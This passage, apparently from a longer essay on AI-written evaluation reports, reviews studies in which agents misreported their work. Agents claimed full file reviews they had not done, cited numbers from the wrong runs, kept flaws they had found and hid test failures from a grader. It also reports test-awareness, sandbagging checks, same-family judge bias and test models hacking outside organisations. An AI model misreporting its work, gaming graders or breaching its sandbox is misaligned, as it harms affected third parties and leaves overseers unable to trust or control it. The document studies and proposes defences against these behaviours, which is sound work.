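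Tool logs showed which files each agent had opened. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's final reply and brief alongside a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened. It sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed full coverage. The researchers call the last two groups misleading. These made up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Across all runs, complete and incomplete, about 55% ended in a misleading report.

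| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete: admitted the gap | Incomplete: left it out | Incomplete: claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |

The combined figure includes both reviews that fail to mention a gap and reviews that deny it, though denying it is more serious. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim of full coverage but usually failed to mention what it had skipped. Across all twelve models, 53% of incomplete reviews contained an explicit false claim. But the generous standard also misses some poor reviews. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, and the researchers never counted these runs as misleading.

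The researchers also planted one to four defects in each collection to see whether the gaps mattered. For example, the billing service stored full payment-card numbers and returned them to users, a fraud alarm had its response switched off, and a backup job reported success when it had failed. Before the experiment, they checked that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it reported nothing once they had repaired the defect.

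Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, at 77%, but their readers would know to send someone back to the files. Readers of the false claims would have no reason to do so.

Agents sometimes missed a defect even though they had read the text containing it. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. It had apparently recognised a familiar argument and written the step as it should have been. A model that summarises test logs could do the same with an anomaly, reporting the expected result instead of the actual one.

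Delegation improved coverage. In a second experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues compared agents that had to use subagents with agents that couldn't. Subagents raised the share of defects found from 50% to 70% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. However, 94% of the incomplete reviews were misleading with subagents, compared with 81% without them. The researchers conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty, but an executive would still have received fewer misleading reports, about 183 instead of 276.

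These rates probably overstate the problem for easier jobs. The study has only five tasks, and the researchers made the collections large and tangled partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. A developer can avoid some of these failures by having ordinary software pass every transcript to the judge, so that no agent chooses which ones to open. The model that summarises the scores could still leave some out.

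The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that training rewards models for appearing to finish a job, because a grader who sees only a confident final answer can't tell whether the model did the work. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its actions, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. GPT-5.6 models still misled readers in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

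### The right number from the wrong run

An agent can also do the work and then report it wrongly. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that nine AI agents had written for the benchmark Into the Unknown, which asks agents to do follow-up research on 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the agents' 135 papers on research integrity.

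In most of the failures, the paper did not match the work the agent had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The judge almost never found overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code.

The researchers then traced 256 numbers from 18 papers back to the agents' files by hand. Of the 211 that were results, 53 lacked proper support. Forty-seven of these were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, model or statistic. One paper credited the proposed method with the baseline's score. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a log entry showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The other six numbers appeared nowhere in the files, though an agent may have calculated some of them without saving the result.

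The sample included many easily traced numbers by design, so 53 out of 211 isn't the overall error rate. Corrected for this, the results imply that between a quarter and a third of the numbers lacked proper support, and that about four in five of those were real values from the wrong source. These figures come from one benchmark and a few papers.

In a safety report, the equivalent mistake would be to present a model's score with safeguards on as its score with safeguards off, which would be a form of spoofing. The obvious check, searching the files for the number, would usually miss this mistake. In the samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, that check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

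A second AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, was a better checker but still not safe to rely on. Given the passage and the three best-matching entries from the files, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers. The researchers' own program, which compares the words around a number with the labels in the files, accepted only seven, but it also failed to confirm most of the properly sourced numbers. A dashboard that displayed "unconfirmed" as "false" would therefore mislabel those numbers.

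### Agents that find a flaw and leave it in

Outsiders found the errors in the previous two studies, but *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often find serious errors in their own work and publish anyway. The researchers gave 100 tasks drawn from published science to each of eight combinations of model and agent software. Each of the 800 runs went from an initial idea to a finished report and ended with the agent reviewing its own work.

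In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical problem during its review but still reported the same conclusion. One agent, which was forecasting the energy needs of heating and cooling systems, found that its baseline was broken and that one line of code would fix it. It didn't fix the baseline, and it opened the abstract with the claim that depended on it. The study also found that the agent overclaimed or concealed negative results in 78.1% of runs, and made claims that its recorded work didn't support in 60.5%.

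The direction of these findings is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. An AI judge counted the failures, and the researchers compared its judgments with those of human experts on 50 runs. Agreement was good, but it may have been inflated because the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the categories. The 82.5% figure is also for a group of failures that the researchers treat as less certain, because identifying them requires a judgment about what the agent understood. The judge found an average of 16 kinds of failure per run, and a run counts once for each kind, regardless of how much that failure affected the conclusion.

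The findings still point to a weakness that a better model might not remove. Fei and colleagues observe that an agent's review of its own work is only more text, and nothing forces the agent to change the report in response. A human safety team has a similar problem when it writes an honest limitations section but doesn't reflect those limitations in the headline. But in an automated pipeline, the developer can program the next step to reject the report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim.

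### When agents reported bad news

The best contrary evidence comes from Kirgis and colleagues. They gave AI agents six days and $3,000 in model use to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors then graded the agents' papers and rejected both, mainly for weak experiments and poor judgment.

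The agents did better at honest reporting than at research. After reading the logs and code, the team found no sign that agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look stronger. The agents had started with more attractive claims but dropped them as contrary evidence came in. In one run, a test of a rival method overturned the paper's main finding. In the other, a new result seemed to reverse a negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

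Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times. The researchers had specifically told the orchestrating agent, which managed the subagents, to double-check their work. It caught all five mistakes, and none reached the final draft.

That instruction probably helped, and it takes almost no effort to add. But the study covers only five runs, so the true detection rate could be far below 100% even though the orchestrator caught all five errors. If it had only a 60% chance of catching each error, it would still catch all five about 8% of the time. The agents also gradually stopped following other instructions, such as those on page limits and time for exploration, so they might stop double-checking during a long evaluation as well.

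The agents did mislead in a subtler way. They sent drafts to several AI reviewing tools, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early versions while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave the lenient review too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A safety report that mentioned only its most lenient reviewer would distort the evidence in the same way.

AI agents' willingness to report negative results may be less comforting in safety work. In ordinary research, an agent that reports "we found no effect" looks honest because the result is disappointing. But in a test for sabotage or dangerous abilities, the company hopes to hear "we found nothing". One of the human graders complained that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed, which he called "a huge leap". An agent that reasoned this way in a safety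 evaluation would clear a model after a handful of weak tests.

### Why a gate works better than a reminder

A checking gate stops a report from moving forward until the system finds the required evidence. Software outside the agent's control decides whether the agent has complied, whereas a prompt to be honest leaves that decision to the agent.

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested a system with two gates. Before a run, the agent has to specify what would prove success, including the files and measurements it will produce. The first gate rejects plans with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, the second gate looks up the run in a separate experiment log and confirms that it exists, that it finished and that the promised files are there. It also checks the measurements if the plan requires them.

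Chen tried three setups on eight small machine-learning tasks. With prompts alone, the agent claimed success on all eight without leaving verifiable evidence for any of them. Chen reports that false claims fell to 25% with the second gate and to zero with both gates. The gates added about two minutes to a total of 24 minutes.

The experiment is too weak to support those exact figures. Chen ran each task once per setup, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far out of date. The 25% consists of two claims that the second gate had blocked, according to the paper's own case studies. If so, the second gate alone would have stopped every false claim, and the first mainly saved time on badly specified runs. The 100% is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the prompt-only setup didn't require the agent to log its evidence.

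The argument for the gates is stronger than the experimental evidence. An agent can write "all tests completed" whether or not it ran them, but it can't get past a working gate without a finished run in the log. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, a software gate could have compared the list of opened files with the full list, without interpreting the report, and sent the agent back to open the rest.

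This kind of gate confirms that evidence exists but doesn't check whether the report interprets it correctly. Most of the wrong numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found came from real files, so Chen's gates might have let them through. Chen's system also sends a task back to have its success criteria revised if a measurement falls outside the agreed range. This would be dangerous in safety testing, because a developer that copied it could end up with an agent that adjusts the pass mark whenever a model fails.

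### What automation changes

The most obvious change is volume. The AutoResearch study alone produced 800 runs and about 73,000 tool calls, far more than a small team could read closely. Automation also speeds up reporting, so an executive could learn about a dangerous result on the day of the test instead of two weeks later. But a company under pressure may gain some of that speed by dropping the human checks on odd runs.

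Reports written by the same model are also more likely to share the same errors. Suppose 20 analysts write one report each, and each analyst has a 5% chance of misunderstanding how to count refusals. On average, one report will be wrong, and it will probably stand out because the other 19 use a different rule. If one model writes all 20 and counts refusals the same way each time, there is a 95% chance that every report is right and a 5% chance that every report is wrong. The average is still one wrong report, but readers won't see any discrepancy between reports that could alert them to the error.

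A developer that reruns a single AI judge can see whether its verdicts are consistent, but might never discover that another judge would reach different ones. The official judge in the Into the Unknown benchmark, GPT-6 Astra, reached the same verdict in all four of its attempts on 90% of the criteria. Yet when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers in a different setup, it passed 12, while the official judge had passed six. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though the difference in leniency between companies could be due to chance.

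When AI systems write the reports, good prose becomes a poor sign of careful work. A detailed, well-organised report used to suggest that somebody had spent days with the evidence, but a model can write one after skimming a few files. In the file reviews, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Dense writing can also hide gaps. The human graders in the NeurIPS experiment found the agents' papers so dense and full of caveats that they had trouble telling what the agents had done.

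Fewer people will have seen the raw record. When a human analyst writes a report, an executive can ask what looked strange, and the analyst may mention a vague unease like the one OpenAI's testers had about the GPT-4o update. If no person has read the transcripts, the executive can question only another model, which may answer from the summary rather than the transcripts. Outsiders often can't check the record either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the run records or random seeds needed to reproduce a result.

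Despite these drawbacks, an AI judge can read every transcript, which no human team could do. The validation figures from Fei and colleagues imply that their judge caught about 81% of the failures that human experts had marked and wrongly flagged about 4% of the cases where the experts had marked none. If ten transcripts out of 10,000 contained serious misconduct, a judge with those rates would flag about eight of the ten, along with some 430 harmless ones. People could then read all 440 or so. If they instead read 440 transcripts picked at random, they would have about a 36% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

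Those error rates come from flawed research, and a judge may do worse on rare misconduct, especially if the tested model is trying to influence it. But the example suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the judge checks every transcript and people read the ones it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The developer would lose most of the benefit if people read only another model's one-paragraph summary of the flagged transcripts.

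The judge's performance also depends on which records it can open. The judge built by Fei and colleagues could open the code, logs and data files, and it caught 81% of the failures. A simpler judge that received only the transcript, in a single request, caught 64%. A developer that wants the gains from automation therefore has to give the judge access to the whole record, which will usually cost more and take longer.

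An AI system also has no career to protect. It won't lose a bonus by delaying a launch, and it doesn't have to face the colleagues who built the model. Human software managers, by their own account, slanted most of their status reports, so removing such motives could significantly reduce bias. But training can create a similar bias without these motives. If a developer trained its reporting agents on executives' ratings of their reports, the agents would learn to write what executives like to read.

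## Can the model being tested influence its own report?

A bias in an AI system matters more when the system is reporting on itself. Developers use their newest models for technical work before release, so a model may help with its own evaluation.

A model can affect its own report in three ways. It may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use. The model, or a closely related one, may score or summarise the results. It may also help write or repair the code that computes them. All three can happen without scheming. A model that is more careful whenever a prompt looks like an exam could produce results that mislead an executive as badly as deliberate deception would.

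Researchers have measured some effect from models recognising tests and from AI judges showing favouritism, but both effects look modest so far. The public evidence on evaluation code shows only that a model had the opportunity to use it to influence its own report.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the decision-maker will expect safer behaviour than the model shows after release, even if every transcript and score in the report is accurate. A model might also deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The decision-maker would then think the model was less capable than it is.

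Recent models are good at spotting tests when asked. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes an experiment in which staff took test transcripts and 89 real employee sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and ended each with a question asking how likely the session was to be an artificial test. Opus 4.8 had some trouble identifying tests that continued a real session on a working computer, but it easily picked out the fully simulated ones. This concerns Anthropic because simulated sessions are its best tool for predicting behaviour in many high-stakes situations. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Opus 4.8 could tell real data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

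A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act on its suspicion. To find out whether test awareness changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with that awareness while Opus 4.8 worked through 200 test scenarios. The model then misbehaved moderately more, particularly by cooperating with misuse, deceiving users and leaving out important information. Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare.

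This is the best evidence that test recognition makes Opus 4.8 look better than it is, because Anthropic changed the model's awareness of being tested instead of just observing it. But suppressing unrelated patterns also increased misbehaviour, though by less, and the intervention lowered the general quality of the model's output. Some of the increase therefore probably came from disturbing the model. A decision-maker should assume that the scores are somewhat too favourable, by an unknown amount.

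Whether the decision-maker can make that allowance depends on what the report includes. The UK institute found no case in which Opus 4.8 spontaneously compromised AI safety research. In the same test, the model said 26.3% of the time that it suspected it was being tested, and the institute advised caution in interpreting the results. A briefing that reported only the lack of sabotage would be accurate but misleading. It should also give the rate of suspicion and, ideally, separate results for the runs in which the model voiced none. Even those runs may include some in which the model suspected a test without saying so.

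When a model recognizes a test, the evaluator sometimes has nothing to report. Apollo Research couldn't get meaningful results from Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being tested. An executive should treat this as missing evidence, but could easily mistake it for a test that found no problems.

The evidence on sandbagging is weaker. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 780 transcripts from Opus 4.8's dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. A researcher reviewed the five that scored above a low cut-off and classed four as ordinary weighing of trade-offs and one as garbled output. This is mildly reassuring, but a grader can find only what shows in a transcript, and a model that withheld a better answer might look like one that didn't know it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still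 lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Opus 4.6 and its own evaluation code

The clearest case of a model working on its own evaluation is in the system card for Opus 4.6. In a short passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems. This infrastructure is the software that launches test runs, records them and computes scores.

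Anthropic itself has identified the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer didn't intend, could influence the systems meant to measure it. The decision-maker would then take a score as a description of the model when it partly reflected the model's changes to the scoring. As with any falsified record, comparing the report with the recorded scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

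The company considered the risk small in this case because it believes models trained under its current practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, which the passage doesn't describe.

Critics call this reasoning circular. Anthropic looked for bad goals partly by running evaluations, and Opus 4.6 had helped to repair the software that ran them. If the model had tampered with that software, Anthropic would expect to find no evidence against it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi relays the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's broader objection to Opus 4.6 or other Claude models doing so much of the evaluating. thezvi would probably have been comfortable with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly, but thinks the company didn't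 allow enough time.

The circularity objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine all of Anthropic's evidence. The company also drew on outside testers, studies of the model's internal workings and reports from pilot users. Opus 4.6 would have needed to do much more than alter some test software to hide bad goals from all of these sources.

Repaired code also had limited influence on one of the main decisions, which was whether Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model's benchmark scores were roughly high enough that the company could not easily rule this out, so the tests had not made it look weak. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools, although some thought it might with a powerful enough scaffold. Faulty scoring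 code couldn't directly change what those employees had seen the model do. It could have had more effect on the reliability of Anthropic's claims about the model's goals and honesty, which depend more on tests.

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern the model's goals, so neither covers an ordinary mistake. A model asked to fix a crashed test might make the error message disappear and leave the score wrong, and agents often report success on work they haven't finished. Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Opus 4.6 seems more likely to have distorted its own results through such mistakes than through deliberate sabotage, and an executive would find them just as hard to notice.

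Nobody appears to have shown that Opus 4.6 changed any result, by accident or otherwise. Outsiders can't do much to find out whether it did, because the passage doesn't identify the evaluations the model repaired or explain how staff reviewed its changes.

Later cards have done little to settle the matter. The table of contents for the Opus 4.8 card lists no section on the subject, but the card describes an early version of that model changing a setting so that test software would run one of its commands with extra permissions. The model was trying to access files, not improve a safety score. The incident still shows that a model may interfere with test software when doing so helps with a task.

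Anthropic has also become less confident about its models in general. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, keeps the rating at "low". These ratings cover later models and don't show that Opus 4.6 had bad goals. But Anthropic's first defence of Opus 4.6 was a general claim about how it trains models, which it would have to make more cautiously today.

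### Judges from the same family

According to the model's card, other Claude models did much of the work of assessing Opus 4.8's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as Anthropic intends.

| Task | Claude model | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise training transcripts and rate how concerning they were | Opus 4.7 | Several hundred thousand transcripts |
| Probe the model in simulated scenarios and score its behaviour | Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training | About 2,600 sessions |
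| Score the model against Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended values | Opus 4.7 | About 1,000 transcripts |
| Look for sandbagging | Mythos Preview | 780 transcripts |
| Check the alignment section for omissions and errors | Mythos Preview | Near-final draft and many internal Slack channels |

The main objection to the card is that these judges may agree because they share assumptions, since they come from one model family and were trained in similar ways. An executive might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Anthropic concedes that the scores Opus 4.7 gave on the constitution "may inherit that model's biases", and that a model may score well because it reasons like its grader. It doesn't think this explains much of Opus 4.8's strong performance, and cites a test of whether Claude models favour models from their own family.

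For that test, staff took transcripts from a smaller model, some of which contained unacceptable actions, and asked each judge to score them from 0 to 10. They told the judge either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had. Any difference in the average score would be favouritism towards the Claude name. Opus 4.8 showed none that Anthropic could measure. Opus 4.7 showed a small but statistically significant bias, which reached 0.4 points in one version of the test. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports a bias of under 0.2 points for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and measurable favouritism in the older Haiku 4.5.

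Some Claude models therefore do show favouritism as judges, but the effect is small where Anthropic has measured it. The most reassuring result is for Opus 4.8, but the judge that scored Opus 4.8 on the constitution was Opus 4.7. A general preference for Claude still can't explain why Opus 4.8 did well in that comparison, because all the other models in it were Claude models too.

A larger limitation is that the experiment changed only the name attached to a transcript, so it cannot rule out blind spots that the two models share. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both regard a certain kind of omission as harmless, Opus 4.7 will overlook it whoever it thinks wrote the transcript. Its measured favouritism will be zero, but its scores for Opus 4.8 will still be too high.

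Mythos Preview's review of the draft shows both the value and the limits of using a related model as a judge. It judged the draft broadly accurate but noted, among other things, that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable. However, when staff first asked for a review without warning Mythos Preview to avoid earlier ones, it found its review of the Opus 4.7 card and produced something very similar, so readers might have mistaken two favourable reviews for two separate judgments.

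A tested model may also try to influence an AI grader directly. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found very rare attempts by Opus 4.8 to get past AI graders. In one case, a grader kept sending the model back to work because tests were failing. The model decided that the grader was wrong and arranged its output so the grader wouldn't see the failures. The grader was part of a work tool, not a safety evaluation, so the incident didn't corrupt a safety score, but it shows that developers can't assume a model won't try to influence an AI grader.

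Such behaviour may be hard to spot in advance. In about 0.1% of the training episodes that Anthropic reviewed, Opus 4.8 wrote about how it might satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Using a preliminary method for reading the model's internal states, Anthropic found unprompted, unwritten thoughts about graders in around 5% of episodes, and signs of an intention to exploit the grader in 0.5%. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 misbehaved less overall than earlier models, and it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. But if the higher figures are even roughly right, a judge that reads only the transcript will miss most of this reasoning.

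Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings in its R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, and noted this when it published the results. The index would overstate automation if the models overrated Claude's contribution, and would hide a danger if they overrated the human contribution. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with human ratings that would show whether either error is more common.

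Small errors in ratings like these could affect a decision. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concludes that AI hasn't produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's later outside estimate for a different internal model was a speedup of about 1.9 times, potentially up to three. An upward correction of just over 5% would take 1.9 past two. METR's estimate gives decision-makers a figure that doesn't come from Claude's ratings, but it can't validate the index, because the speed of research and the share of it that Claude leads are different quantities.

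### Would different judges and frozen code help?

The most direct response to family bias is to use a judge from another developer. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute did this with Petri, a public set of behavioural tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored Opus 4.8 and its competitors on the same 346 scenarios. The six measures cover unwanted behaviour such as deception and sycophancy, so lower scores are better. When the three judges' scores were averaged, Opus 4.8 did better than any other publicly available model on nearly all the measures. If Opus 4.7 had scored Opus 4.8 too low by 0.4 points, the average would have fallen by only about 0.13, a third of the effect it would have had as the only judge.

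Averaging the judges' scores hides their disagreements, so the report should show each score separately. Judge models from different companies may also have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. A developer may hesitate to send transcripts of an unreleased model to a competitor's system. However good the judges are, they can score only the behaviour they see, so a model that recognises the test and changes its behaviour will still mislead them.

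Human scoring of a random sample of transcripts can reveal problems that all the AI judges miss. The sample has to include transcripts that the judge passed. In the sandbagging check, the review of the five flagged transcripts by Anthropic's researcher could expose false alarms but not misses. Staff also read hundreds or thousands of other transcripts, chosen in various ways, for the Opus 4.8 assessment, but only a random selection supports an estimate of how often a judge is wrong.

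The estimate will be rough. Suppose a judge has passed 300,000 transcripts, and people reread a random 300 and find no mistakes. They can be 95% confident that the judge missed problems in no more than about 1% of the transcripts, but that could still be about 3,000. The readers can also overlook subtle problems, and they will never see a run that faulty code dropped before anyone drew the sample.

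To deal with faulty code, a developer could finish and review its evaluation software before the new model can access it, then freeze that version for the tests. If someone could prove the code stayed frozen, an executive would know that the model hadn't altered its own evaluation. The August *Risk Report* already lists code review among the measures that can block harmful actions by models inside Anthropic, although a hurried reviewer may approve a change without understanding it.

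Freezing the code would be hardest in the situation Anthropic described with Opus 4.6, when tests break shortly before a release. A ban on using the new model would slow the repairs, and if staff turned to an older Claude model instead, they would be relying on a model related to the one under test. It would be safer for a person to approve each repair and for the team to rerun the repaired test on an older model whose score it already knows. An unexplained change in that score would reveal many errors, but not those that affect only the new model, for instance because its runs are longer than any the software has handled before.

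## How can a misleading report be detected?

Independent judges and frozen code make errors less likely, but a committee still receives a finished report and has to decide how far to trust it. Its staff can check the report in six main ways, roughly in order of increasing effort: trace its numbers to the logs, recompute them, read a sample of transcripts, plant known problems, give the same data to a second team, and run the test again. Omissions are harder to notice, but reporting standards can help.

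### Trace the numbers and recompute them

Tracing a number means finding the log entry it came from and confirming that the entry describes the same model, test and setting. Searching for the digits alone isn't enough. One of the AI-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

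One checking program matches a reported number's context to the labels in the files and also tests whether the match could be a coincidence. For a reported value of 0.4583, it scores ten decoys between 0.4573 and 0.4593 and certifies the reported value only if it scores better than every decoy. Human labellers agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications (92%), but it could certify only 23% of the claims.

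In a report with 200 numbers, a program like this would certify about 46, around four of them wrongly, and leave 154 for staff to trace by hand. Most of those 154 would probably be fine, since the labellers could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another. Tracing is reliable only if the logs are genuine, which may take cryptographic checks to establish.

Staff can recompute a figure by applying the report's stated scoring rule to the result of each task. They will quickly discover if the report doesn't state how it counted refusals or cheating. They can find some errors without these results. For example, a success rate of 83% over 20 runs is impossible, because 16 successes would give 80% and 17 would give 85%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a similar check in psychology, where software recalculated roughly 250,000 published statistics and found at least one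 inconsistency in about half of the papers. Many of the inconsistencies may have been harmless slips, but they suggest that authors and reviewers don't reliably catch arithmetic errors.

If a long report contains more claims than staff can check, they can check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the claims are false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen claims are all true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 5% of the claims are false, a 95% chance of finding one requires 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so staff need to check 59 claims. If only 1% are false, they need to check 299.

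The formula assumes a very long report. In a report of 200 claims with ten false ones, 51 checks are enough, because each sound claim staff set aside makes the next one slightly more likely to be false. But even if 59 claims sampled from a 200-claim report are all sound, as many as eight false claims could plausibly remain among the rest.

Random checking is also likely to miss a single decisive error. If the only false claim among the 200 is that the model stayed below the danger threshold, 59 random checks have a 30% chance of including it. Staff should check every claim the recommendation depends on and sample the rest.

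### The breaches nobody had noticed

Reading transcripts takes longer than checking numbers, and in 2026 several developers discovered serious incidents in their own files. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking ability for the main developers. In some of its tests, models that should have been offline reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular confirmed that the breaches involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

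| Developer | When the tests ran | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onwards | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
| OpenAI | No date given | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Google | May | Irregular or Google, in July | 18 September |

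Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for anything similar. It found suspicious runs on the first day, stopped all its cyber evaluations, and had identified three incidents by the end of the second day. The oldest records were then about three months old.

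Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the tests were connected to the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI two days later that OpenAI's models had also been involved in an incident. A scandal at one company prompted a search at another, which seems to have exposed a problem that affected four companies.

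It's less clear whether Google or Irregular first noticed the incidents involving Google's model. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) also says Google was notified at the end of July. But *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* (The Brussels Times) reports Google's statement that it detected the incidents in July and opened an investigation. Both accounts could be true if Irregular's warning led Google to search its records. Google seems to have given its account only in statements to the press, which don't describe any such search.

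The public found out about Google's incidents last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which traces the staggered disclosures. Google had decided that the incidents didn't require a public announcement and confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

### Would reading more transcripts have helped?

Someone reading a small random sample of transcripts would almost certainly have missed the breaches. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them contained the three incidents. A person who read 300 at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing any of the six. To have a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000, or 39% of the total.

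Reviewers would also have had to read the transcripts to the end. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. It concludes that manual review is insufficient but still necessary, and these figures support that conclusion.

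A targeted search works much better for rare events. If a test is supposed to be offline, software can search for runs that contacted a public internet address, and people can read only those. Ordinary security alarms are less useful because, as Irregular points out, they flag nearly everything a model does in a hacking test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught a separate breach during its tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. The evaluation had begun three days earlier, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, OpenAI reports. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so it couldn't treat every outside connection as suspicious. Three days is a long time for an agent to act unsupervised, though much shorter than three months.

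Even a good search can miss incidents in transcripts that nobody included. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the transcripts for its July review, and the agent missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. A committee should ask for a list of all test runs from a source other than the person who assembled the transcripts, such as the system that launches the runs, and check the transcripts against that list.

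Anthropic then ran a much wider search, using software to scan about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and Claude to review the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Apart from the poor monitoring, the way the tests reported results may have contributed to the delay. Each test measured whether a model could find a hidden piece of information, and a report that records only success or failure has no obvious place to mention that the model attacked a stranger's database. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations of a kind it regularly runs before release, yet the company says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

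Outsiders still can't do most of these checks. The Record notes that Irregular hasn't given a total number of incidents. US Representative Casar complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had failed to release the logs he had asked for (Casar, 2026). Anthropic has since published the transcript that concerns it most, but said in July that it couldn't release the others yet without exposing the affected organisations.

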